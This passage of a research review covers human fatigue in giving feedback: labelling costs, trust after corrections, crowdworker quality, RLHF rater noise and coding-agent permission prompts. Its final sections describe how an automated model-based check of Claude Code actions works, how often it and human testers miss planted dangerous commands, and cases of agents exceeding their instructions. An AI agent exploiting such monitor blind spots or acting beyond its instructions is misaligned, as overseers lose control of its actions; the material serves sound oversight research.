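including indirect wins, such as A's win over D by way of B. A then scores 3, B and C score 0, and D scores −3. Four choices have ranked four designs, although B and C remain tied.

Now suppose the user gets tired and carelessly prefers D to A. A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, so the preferences form a circle. Every design indirectly beats every other one, and all four scores are 0. A practical system would need to break these circles, for example by giving recent choices more weight than old ones. The UIUC Office of Technology Management, which handles inventions from the University of Illinois, likewise warns that asking for fewer evaluations doesn't help if the user can't judge consistently.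 This is a problem for a method meant to relieve tired users, because they are likely to answer inconsistently.

A substitute can go wrong even if the user is alert. Takagi notes that a simple measure of similarity gives every feature equal weight, but eyebrows and mouths affect the impression of a face much more than hair or noses. People also score designs relative to others in the same generation, so scores from different generations may not be comparable. Ji and Chen had the same problem when people rated game-playing agents over ten minutes.

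*Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* tested substitutes for users' scores on the design of a tiny vibrating mass for a micromachine. Four hand-written rules predicted the user's score correctly 77% of the time, which the researchers count as a 51% reduction in human effort. Four machine-learning methods did well on validation tests but worse on data from users, because people scored the designs so differently. A wrong prediction could discard a design the user would have loved, without the user ever seeing it.

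Quiroz, Louis and colleagues reduced the work in a different way, by having the user pick a favourite from a small sample of a large population once every few generations. This cut the number of evaluations tenfold compared with a standard interactive algorithm. But they tested it on Onemax, a standard problem in which the best answer is a string of ones. This test can measure how many evaluations are saved, but not whether people find the remaining ones less tiring or make them more carefully.

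### Fewer labels or less work

Research on active learning has often counted labels as if each took the same effort. In 2008 Burr Settles, Mark Craven and Lewis Friedland examined the time annotators spent on four real labelling tasks. In some tasks the time varied considerably from item to item, and it could also depend on the annotator. Some of the variation was random, since annotators slow down slightly when they are tired and stop for interruptions such as phone calls. A learner that ignored these differences in labelling time could end up saving no more time than one that chose its examples at random.

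The items that are hardest for a model may also be long or ambiguous, so always choosing them could halve the number of labels needed without reducing the time users spend labeling.

Choosing examples well can still save a lot of time. In *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) used a model of annotation time to compare methods by hours of work. The task was to mark the part of speech of each word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Active learning needed 77% fewer hours than random selection to reach 96.5% accuracy.

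### When to stop asking

A learner that takes time into account can choose the question that provides the most information per second. If the model gives an item a probability $p$ of belonging to one of two classes, its uncertainty in bits is

$$I = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 when the model has no idea and 0 when it is certain. A correct label removes the uncertainty, so the learner should ask about the item with the highest $I/t$, where $t$ is the time the label takes. Here are three items with invented numbers:

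| Item | Model's probabilities | Information in the label | Time to label | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long report | 50% and 50% | 1.00 bit | 40 seconds | 0.025 |
| Short email | 80% and 20% | 0.72 bits | 12 seconds | 0.060 |
| Headline | 95% and 5% | 0.29 bits | 8 seconds | 0.036 |

A learner that ignored time would choose the report, because its label contains the most information. But in two minutes a person could get 3 bits from labeling three such reports or 7.2 bits from labeling ten such emails. This calculation counts only the reduction in uncertainty about the labeled items themselves. A label is worth more if it also helps the model classify thousands of similar items.

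To decide when to stop, the learner also needs to know how much the user values the information. Suppose one bit is worth 30 seconds of the user's effort. An email label is then worth about 21.7 seconds. If the user tires, so that each answer costs the equivalent of half a second more than the last, the cost of the $n$th answer is

$$c_n = 12 + 0.5(n-1)$$

The 20th answer takes 21.5 seconds and is the last one worth asking for; the 21st takes 22 seconds. The first 20 answers together produce a net benefit equivalent to about 98 seconds. If the learner goes on to ask for 40, the answers take slightly more time than they are worth in total, so the user would have been better off answering none.

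If the user never tires, but each label is worth 2% less than the last because the model is learning, the learner should stop after 30 questions. If the user also tires, it should stop after 11. A rest that brought the time per answer back to 12 seconds would then make the 12th question worthwhile.

Labels can lose value much faster than this. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) had people review 20 emails that a classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. A weak version of the classifier had learned from 16 emails and a strong one from 200. Retraining on the participants' labels after the experiment raised the weak classifier's accuracy from 76.5% to an average of 83.6%, but the strong one's only from 94.4% to 95.1%. The weak classifier's gain was about ten times as large. The difference was smaller as a share of the remaining errors,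 with retraining removing 30% of the weak classifier's errors and about 13% of the strong one's.

Some participants instead named the three words in each email that best revealed its topic. This improved both models more, to 86.2% and 95.8%. The researchers don't report how long each kind of answer took, so it isn't clear which kind improved the models more for the time people spent.

### When correcting takes longer than starting again

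Many systems ask people to check a guess instead of supplying the answer themselves. This saves work only if the guesses are good enough. *On Interactive Machine Learning and the Potential of Cognitive Feedback* (Michael, Acklin and Scheuerman, 2020) gives the example of GRAIT, a program that helps analysts trace the outlines of lakes and other regions in overhead images. GRAIT places a few points along the shore, and the analyst drags any wrong ones into place before the program continues. In a test on 16 images, it placed 84% of the points correctly.

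GRAIT estimates how likely each point is to be wrong and tries to include only about two wrong points in each batch. But its estimates were too low for the last of four images of Johnson Lake, in Washington State, because the water had receded and the program had learned the shore's old position from the earlier images. In the researchers' example, it places ten points, eight of them wrong, and fixing them takes the analyst longer than drawing the shore by hand would have.

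They give no timings, but the break-even point is easy to work out. If checking a point takes $k$ seconds, correcting a wrong one takes another $r$ seconds and placing one by hand takes $m$ seconds, the program saves time only when its error rate $e$ satisfies

$$k + e\,r < m$$

Suppose checking a point takes 1 second, correcting a wrong one takes 3 more, and placing one by hand takes 2.5. The program then saves time only if fewer than half of its points are wrong. Ten points take 25 seconds by hand. With the program, they take about 15 seconds if 16% are wrong and 34 seconds if 80% are wrong. Giving up on the program at the higher error rate is sensible and isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue.

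An analyst may also stop paying close attention when given too little work. An accurate program that shows only a few points at a time leaves the analyst waiting. Michael and colleagues suggest asking users whether the workload is too little, too much or fine, and adjusting the batches accordingly. That could help, but it also gives users another question to answer in every round.

### Nine images in four seconds

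Analysts using GRAIT can take as long as they like over each batch. In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023) had 18 volunteers label pictures of cats and dogs under a time limit, with one, three, six or nine pictures on screen at a time. The paper gives the limit as four seconds per screen, however many pictures appeared, although the instructions to participants mention three seconds. Four seconds allows 0.44 seconds per picture when there are nine.

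A separate, untrained classifier learned from each stream of 30 pictures. Once the classifier could make predictions, the program preselected a label for each picture, and the volunteer had to click only if the label was wrong. In one condition, the volunteer saw every picture. In the other, an active-learning method hid pictures for which the classifier's confidence was high, so the volunteer saw 62% of the pictures on average.

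People's answers were fairly accurate when they labelled one or three pictures at a time, less accurate with six and worse still with nine. With one or three pictures, classifiers trained on these answers performed about as well as classifiers trained on perfect answers. With six, they started out behind but largely caught up, and with nine a gap remained. A simulation with an oracle, which always answers correctly, would therefore have predicted performance well for one or three pictures but poorly for nine.

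Hiding some of the pictures helped when people were overloaded. When they had time to look at all of them, it brought no benefit and may have hurt slightly. The method was fairly good at choosing what to hide, since the classifier labeled about 85% of the hidden pictures correctly, compared with 64% of those it showed. Still, about one in seven hidden pictures had a wrong label that nobody had a chance to correct.

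Accumulated fatigue probably explains little of the decline, because each stretch of labelling lasted about two minutes, at four seconds per screen, and the volunteers had breaks in between. But everyone did the conditions in the same order, from one picture to nine, so any tiredness would have made the harder conditions look worse. At each level, they also saw all the pictures first and the reduced set second, so practice may have favoured the reduced set.

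The program treated an untouched label as an answer, whether the volunteer had agreed with it, missed it or run out of time. The accuracy of the "human" feedback is hard to interpret because it appears to include the classifier's own guesses, so it could rise as the classifier improved even if the volunteer did nothing. When the classifier was wrong and the volunteer was too slow to correct it, the classifier was trained on its own wrong label. TAMER avoids this problem because it learns nothing when the user gives no feedback.

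### Correcting a system and trusting it less

Giving feedback can also change what people think of the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, expected people to trust a system more if it improved after they corrected it, and less if it didn't. They analysed results from 153 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, after excluding four who often failed to recognise which images were right or wrong.

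Each participant reviewed 90 images in three rounds of 30. The researchers had drawn boxes on the images and presented them as a system's detections of human faces. They put some boxes where there was no face and left some faces unmarked. They divided participants into six groups, one for each combination of two kinds of task and three patterns of accuracy.

In the feedback groups, people deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. In the other groups, people only said whether each image was right or wrong, and the researchers told them their answers would go to the research team at the end. Over the three rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 80% to 70%. Everyone saw 18 images with errors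 in total.

After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy, and at the end they rated their agreement with three statements, such as "The system performs reliably". People who gave feedback estimated lower accuracy and reported less trust (p < 0.01 for both). The researchers found no sign that either effect depended on whether the system had improved. Both effects were small, accounting for roughly 4% and 5% of the variation between answers.

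People who gave feedback and people who gave none described the system's changes in much the same way when asked, and both groups noticed whether it had got better or worse. Among those who gave feedback, people who saw the system improve were more inclined to believe it had used their corrections than people who saw no change. But they trusted it less than people who had watched the same improvement without correcting anything.

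Honeycutt and colleagues think correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. A person only has to confirm a correctly labeled image, but spends time deleting and drawing boxes on a wrong one. This extra work may also have annoyed people. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the feedback groups had more to do, waited longer and believed they were training the system. Their lower estimates of its accuracy may be right, since people who didn't make corrections may have been too generous.

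The result also doesn't show that lower trust makes people stop giving feedback, because everyone in the feedback groups had to respond to every image. Someone who trusts a system less might check it more carefully or stop using it. The effect may also depend on the task, since the same researchers' 2026 experiments gave opposite results for images and text.

### When the chance to correct raises trust

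Smith-Renner and colleagues found the opposite effect on trust with their weak email classifier. They ran one experiment with each classifier, recruited 180 people for each, and analysed 178 in the first. One group gave no feedback, another could correct or confirm each label, and a third could name three important words. As an explanation, half of each group also saw the three words in the email that had most influenced the classifier.

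With the weak classifier, both kinds of feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. Explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, apparently because they revealed that the classifier relied on poor clues. People who saw its faults but could do nothing about them had the worst experience.

With the strong classifier, frustration was low in every group, but trust depended on the combination of feedback and explanation. People who had to name important words without seeing which words the classifier relied on trusted it less than people who neither named words nor saw an explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that users may not want to give detailed feedback if they can't see why the system needs it.

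The two teams' results may differ because of when the promised update came. Honeycutt's participants made corrections, waited and then saw new mistakes. Smith-Renner's participants believed that the classifier would learn only after they had finished all 20 emails, so they never saw it make mistakes after an update and could still hope that their work would help. The difference in effort may also matter, because clicking "hockey" is easier than drawing a box around a face. But the experiments used different tasks and asked different questions about trust, and neither team tested either explanation.

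The results are closer on perceived accuracy. People who named words for the weak classifier thought it was less accurate than people who gave no feedback did, but trusted it more. This fits the idea that working on mistakes makes them more noticeable. Trust seems to also depend on something else, perhaps whether people expect the mistakes to disappear.

Many people expected the classifier to improve even without feedback. In the experiment with the weak classifier, 47% of those who gave no feedback thought it would do better on the next set of emails. When shown an email it had misclassified, 53% predicted that it would now get the answer right. Some said that such programs learn from their mistakes as they run. A person who believes this has less reason to spend time on corrections. Even so, participants in every group said that being able to give feedback was important, rating it 6.4 out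 of 7 on average. The researchers did not test how long people would keep giving feedback.

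## Paid annotators: does quality fall over long labelling work?

Accuracy barely changed in a study of several thousand paid annotators, who repeat the same small task for days or weeks. If giving feedback wears people out, work that long should show it. Few of the experiments described so far kept anyone at work for even an hour.

### Nine million annotations

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, followed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk as they helped build Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated photographs. There were three jobs, priced so that people could earn about $6 an hour. In the first, 2,674 people wrote roughly 5.4 million short descriptions of parts of images over nine months. In the second, 2,179 people wrote roughly 830,000 questions with answers over three months. In the third, 3,913 people voted on whether those questions and answers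 were right, also over three months. The paper gives the total number of votes as 2.5 million in one place and 2.7 million in another.

In each job, the most active 20% of workers completed about 90% of the tasks. The top 1% of description writers averaged 5,455 tasks each, or about 45 eight-hour days at four minutes per task.

The researchers compared the start and end of each person's record, using only people who had completed at least 100 tasks. They counted a description or question as accurate if a majority of other workers judged it true, and a vote as accurate if it matched the majority.

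| Job | People with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing descriptions | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Voting | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

If the voters had also grown careless, they might have missed a decline in the work they were judging, so the researchers judged 1,000 items themselves. They agreed with the majority vote on 98.2%. Six months later, new voters gave the same verdict on 99.3% of another 15,000 items.

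The share of wrong descriptions rose from 2.1% to 3.4%, but accuracy at the start varied so much between people (a standard deviation of 12 points) that the rise may be due to chance. Voters also became about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per vote to under 3.4, and agreed with the majority no less often, so practice explains the faster voting better than carelessness does.

*Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011) found that workers who did more tasks were slightly more accurate, although the number of tasks explained less than 3% of the variation in accuracy. This compares different people, so it may only mean that better workers stay longer.

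### True but useless

A description can be accurate but uninformative, so the accuracy score misses one kind of decline. Hata and colleagues therefore also measured repetition, using the share of two-word sequences that were unique across consecutive tasks. That share fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. Most people changed little, but a few ended up writing stock sentences that fitted almost any photograph. The researchers classed about 7% of description writers and 2% of question writers as "satisficers", people who do the least work that will be accepted.

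The study's time scale also hides any decline within a day, because the researchers measured time as a percentage of each person's "lifetime" on the job, from first task to last. Suppose someone is 98% accurate in the first hour of every working day and 90% accurate in the fourth. Their average accuracy is the same in the first week and the tenth, so the lifetime curve is flat. The study is good evidence against a decline that builds up over weeks, but weak evidence about what happens during a day.

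### Leaving, screening and pay

Tired workers may leave. The accuracy figures cover only workers who reached 100 tasks, who made up about a quarter of the description writers, 6% of the question writers and 5% of the voters. Hata and colleagues suggest that people on Mechanical Turk stop or take a break when they feel tired. They contrast this with research on US Air Force personnel, whose performance kept deteriorating during long compulsory shifts.

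Workers quitting can't fully explain why accuracy didn't fall, because the researchers followed each person up to their last task. Workers who got worse long before they quit would have lowered the accuracy at the end. So among people who did more than 100 tasks, either few got worse or those who did quit soon afterwards.

Screening probably also helped. The jobs were open only to US workers with an approval rating of at least 95% on earlier work, which kept out many careless workers. The study can't isolate the effect of pay because it had no group that was unpaid or paid at a different rate.

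The researchers tested whether workers settle at the lowest quality that still gets them paid. They gave 1,134 people batches of 58 yes-or-no questions about whether a phrase matched part of a picture. Each batch contained three attention checks with known answers. For some workers, the researchers accepted a batch only if the worker had answered at least 96% of the last 30 checks correctly. For others, the threshold was 70%. Half of the workers in each group could see their rating and the threshold.

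Average accuracy was between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, and neither the threshold nor its visibility had a significant effect. People who knew they needed only 70% still averaged 93.6%. The threshold mainly changed how long people stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see the 96% threshold, 200 stopped once their rating fell below it.

The attention checks were deliberately obvious. One asked whether "a very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress. A worker could pass every check while barely thinking about the harder questions, so the experiment shows that workers didn't become grossly careless, but it can't rule out a smaller loss of effort.

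Some people were consistently more accurate than others. Among question writers with at least 200 tasks, accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when assuming that everyone was average. Choosing good workers early may matter more to a labelling project than watching for tiredness later.

### Two teams over several weeks

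Not all smaller projects are as stable. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people marked techniques of social influence in text and labelled some of the texts again at the end of a long project. They became faster throughout. Agreement between them barely changed, going from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three students labelled tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. Their longer runs of identical labels suggest inattention, but the timing makes it hard to separate fatigue from other causes. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, while agreement held steady. Agreement dropped most sharply in the fifth batch, around the end of an academic quarter, when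 students have many tests and deadlines.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet. When all three labels came within a minute, agreement was 0.98, and when they were over a day apart it was 0.65. Near-perfect agreement is surprising because the line between negative and neutral is blurry. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but they may have sat together and talked about the tweets during the early batches. If so, part of the later drop in agreement would reflect the students starting to judge independently rather than worse labelling.

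### The previous item

Annotators can also go wrong within a sitting because each item colours their view of the next. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this in existing datasets, including one in which workers rated machine translations on a 100-point scale. There were 12 sets of 100 sentences, and at least 15 people rated each set. The researchers fitted

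$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \text{noise}$$

where $Y_t$ is a worker's score for the current sentence, $Y_{t-1}$ is that worker's score for the sentence before and $G_t$ is the sentence's average score from many workers. If people judged each sentence on its own, $\beta_1$ would be zero. These are the values for each third of the task:

| Workers | First third | Middle third | Last third |
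|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Rejected for poor work | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

Among good and moderate workers, the influence of the previous answer shrank by about two thirds or more, probably because they were learning how to use the scale. If tired people leaned more on their previous answer, that influence should have grown. Among rejected workers it rose somewhat in the last third, but Mathur and colleagues see no trend there and think these people may not have been trying hard enough at any stage.

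The quality of the previous translation had a small but consistent effect on scores. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good one than after a bad one. Averaging 15 people's scores only reduced the gap to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each person a different random order so that the errors cancel out. Shuffling also spreads the judgements people make when tired evenly over the items, though it doesn't make those judgements better.

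On tasks with two possible answers, workers were instead less likely to repeat their previous answer. When judging which of two events had happened first, good workers had about 43% lower odds of giving an answer if they had just given it. They may have felt that the same answer was unlikely to be correct twice in a row.

One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a similar contrast. Texts seemed more objective when they followed several highly subjective ones. The paper also cites Beck and colleagues (2024), who found order effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language. All of these effects can change scores during a session even if nobody gets tired.

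### Comics and a small gamble

If fatigue is the problem, rest should help. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) offered Mechanical Turk workers at least an hour of rating Wikipedia articles, merging duplicate database entries or identifying images. Some workers got no breaks, some occasionally got a comic to read, and some got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds. Each of the nine combinations of task and break condition had 30 workers.

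The researchers report regression coefficients, which convert to roughly these numbers of tasks per worker:

| Task | No breaks | Game | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Merging entries | 13 | 17 | 36 |
| Identifying images | 48 | 22 | 71 |

The comic and game breaks both significantly increased the number of articles people rated, and the comic also helped with merging. The game significantly reduced the number of images people identified, perhaps because it interrupted a quick and easy rhythm. The differences for the comic on identifying images and the game on merging could be due to chance.

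The breaks affected how long people were willing to keep working, but accuracy improved only slightly, and not significantly. This looks more like relief from boredom than recovery from exhaustion, since a comic gives people something new to look at but not much rest. A group that paused and did nothing would have helped to distinguish the two, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Raters who train language models

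Companies use paid raters to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, a reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$, so that

$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 80% when the gap is 1.39. The company then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

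Careless choices do different kinds of damage depending on how raters make them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who judges a share $\eta$ of comparisons properly and flips a coin for the rest:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

Suppose a careful rater would choose A 80% of the time, so $p = 0.8$. If the rater flips a coin for 30% of comparisons, the rater chooses A 71% of the time and the gap in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. The reward model gets a weaker signal but still ranks A first.

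Suppose two answers are equally good, but in 20% of comparisons the rater picks the longer one without reading either. The longer answer then wins 60% of the time, and the reward model gives it a bonus of about 0.41 for its length. More labels from similar raters won't remove this bonus, because their errors also favour the longer answer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about raters under psychological strain, and the mathematics applies equally to tired ones. They add that later training can enlarge the error. In the ideal case, a bonus of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With an invented $\lambda$ of 0.2, the length bonus would multiply the longer answer's odds by about 7.6. They propose an audit and don't show that any company's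 raters have caused such a shift.

### What is known about their shifts

Direct evidence about preference raters covers only short sessions. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) analysed 94 online participants who each rated 20 pairs of chatbot answers, either as text or as speech. Average ratings did not drift over the session, but people sped up. The reported rates imply that readers spent around 40% less time on the last pair than on the first, and listeners about 25% less.

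Broukhim and colleagues interpret this as growing efficiency. That may be right, but a steady average doesn't prove steady judgement, since someone moving the slider at random could also produce a steady average. Longer answers got higher ratings, especially in text, but the analysis doesn't test whether this preference grew over the session. The task was also short for readers, who took only about 26 minutes to judge 20 pairs.

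*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a longer test, in which seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories. At the overall median of 5.2 minutes per pair, this would take about five hours. The researchers plotted each person's times in order to look for fatigue. They report that one reader, who worked much faster than several of the others, kept a steady pace and showed no sign of rushing. But these times can't distinguish a reader who concentrated for five minutes from one whose mind wandered.

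Raters may prefer longer answers as a shortcut, but this is hard to distinguish from careful judgement. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), about 66% of raters' above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. The better answers also tended to be longer, so careful raters could have produced much of this association. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that reward models tend to favour longer answers, and that human raters may do so too. This evidence does not show that people rely on length more when they are tired.

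Raters are inconsistent even without a long shift. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their first choices, and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. A company that found the same agreement between morning and evening choices would therefore be unable to conclude that its raters were tired.

A labelling team could test whether quality falls by repeating some comparisons in the first and last hours of a shift, and others in the first hours of two different days. If annotators changed their choices more often within a shift than between days, fatigue would be a likely cause. Recordings of how annotators read could also help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read the answers, so less re-reading late in a shift would be a warning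 sign.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how preference raters' agreement, accuracy or use of shortcuts changes over a full working day. Datasets available to outsiders often include timestamps but, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, usually leave out time on task, breaks and workload. Researchers sometimes simulate the missing data. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (2025), a master's thesis, describes a system that chooses annotators partly by their simulated tiredness.

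### Users who rate for nothing

Unpaid users rarely rate enough responses to tire of it. Google's developers rated 0.6% of their coding assistant's responses, and Nam and colleagues found at least one rating in about 2% of conversations. These are totals for nine weeks, so they don't show whether ratings became rarer over time. The companies behind the large consumer chatbots don't seem to publish comparable figures.

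People give far more feedback when they have agreed to do so. In a trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 recruited users submitted 96 pieces of feedback for 111 conversations, and even the least responsive submitted 6 for 9. They were testing a specialised medical tool, so their agreement to give feedback is not the only difference between them and Google's developers. Still, the gap is so wide that low rating rates probably have more to do with whether users have agreed to give feedback than with how tiring it is to press a button.

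Developers can also look for feedback in what users type next, but praise is scarce there too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and explains that satisfied users often end the conversation. Complaints are more common but harder to interpret, because a user may be annoyed by a refusal or have written a confusing prompt. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls such messages a noisy signal for training.

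Ratings from a few users mislead when some experiences prompt more ratings than others. If a share $q$ of answers is good, and users rate good answers with probability $c_g$ and bad ones with probability $c_b$, the share of ratings that are positive is

$$\frac{q\,c_g}{q\,c_g + (1-q)\,c_b}$$

Suppose 90,000 of 100,000 answers are good, and users rate 0.3% of the good ones and 3.3% of the bad ones. That gives 270 positive ratings and 330 negative ones, an overall rate of 0.6%, the same as at Google. Only 45% of the ratings are positive, although 90% of the answers are good.

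The bias can also change over time. If the most frustrated users leave, as some of Google's developers may have done, fewer people are left to complain, and the ratings improve with no change in the answers. With the numbers above, halving the rate at which users rate bad answers would raise the positive share from 45% to 62%. A developer comparing the two figures might conclude that the new version of the chatbot was better.

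## Coding agents: people who approve nearly every permission request

Most chatbot users ignore the rating buttons, but users of a coding agent have to answer its permission prompts. Any loss of attention therefore shows up only in what they approve.

### What the prompt asks

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. To fix a failing test, for example, it might read the code, change a file, install a package and run the test again. When an action needs approval, the user sees it and allows or refuses it. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, originally needed approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

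These requests add up quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, though not all needed approval. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

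### Approving 97% of prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company doesn't describe the sample behind either number, so the approval rate may not have actually risen.

Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users are clicking by reflex. But most commands are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer should approve those. If a share $h$ of commands is harmful, and a reviewer stops a share $c$ of the harmful ones and refuses a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the approval rate is

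$$1 - hc - (1-h)f$$

Suppose one command in 200 is harmful. A reviewer who refuses exactly those commands approves 99.5% of prompts, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. Real users approve less than 99.5%. If harmful commands are this rare, most refusals must be for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach. One can therefore infer almost nothing from the approval rate about how many harmful commands people would catch.

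The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests, so they are evidently willing to say no. But a plan normally comes at the start of a task, before most of the permission requests, and it concerns decisions that users like to keep. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Rejecting a plan may also just be a way of asking for changes. The gap between the two rejection rates therefore doesn't measure users' attention.

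Salerno and colleagues also surveyed developers, and 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, which would be a sensible way to ration attention if they really do it.

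*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear of more problems and see more prompts.

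Sometimes reading a permission request carefully wouldn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

### Standing permissions

Many users get rid of the prompts. In Claude Code, they can write an allow-rule, which approves a type of command in advance, click "don't ask again", or switch to a bypass mode that turns off permission checks.

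By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter rule is almost as broad, since a Python script can delete files or send them to another computer. If these percentages refer to all active users, as they seem to, nearly everyone with an allow-rule has one that allows almost anything.

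62% of users had tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people were shown. Allow-rules remove prompts that people would have approved anyway, and bypass mode removes prompts for the users least inclined to read them. Both should lower the approval rate among the remaining prompts, so the share of all commands that run without a refusal is probably higher than 97%.

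A standing permission can be reasonable. A user who runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, has less need to check each step. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. The risk of a standing permission is that the user approves commands before seeing them. Of 290 reports of agents mishandling files collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't measure how often standing permissions cause harm.

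### One dangerous command in each session

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, an experimenter has to know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew that this was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was measuring.

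Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with the decisions its automated check, "auto mode", made on the same commands.

The check is a language model that decides whether to allow an action. In the version described in Anthropic's earlier post, it reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever was flagged.

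People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that people approved, while people stopped 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
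| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers should have stopped about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They stopped only 6, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

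Anthropic doesn't report how often either of them stopped harmless commands in this study. This matters because a reviewer could catch every harmful command by refusing everything. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic warned that the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

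### Most of the failure came early

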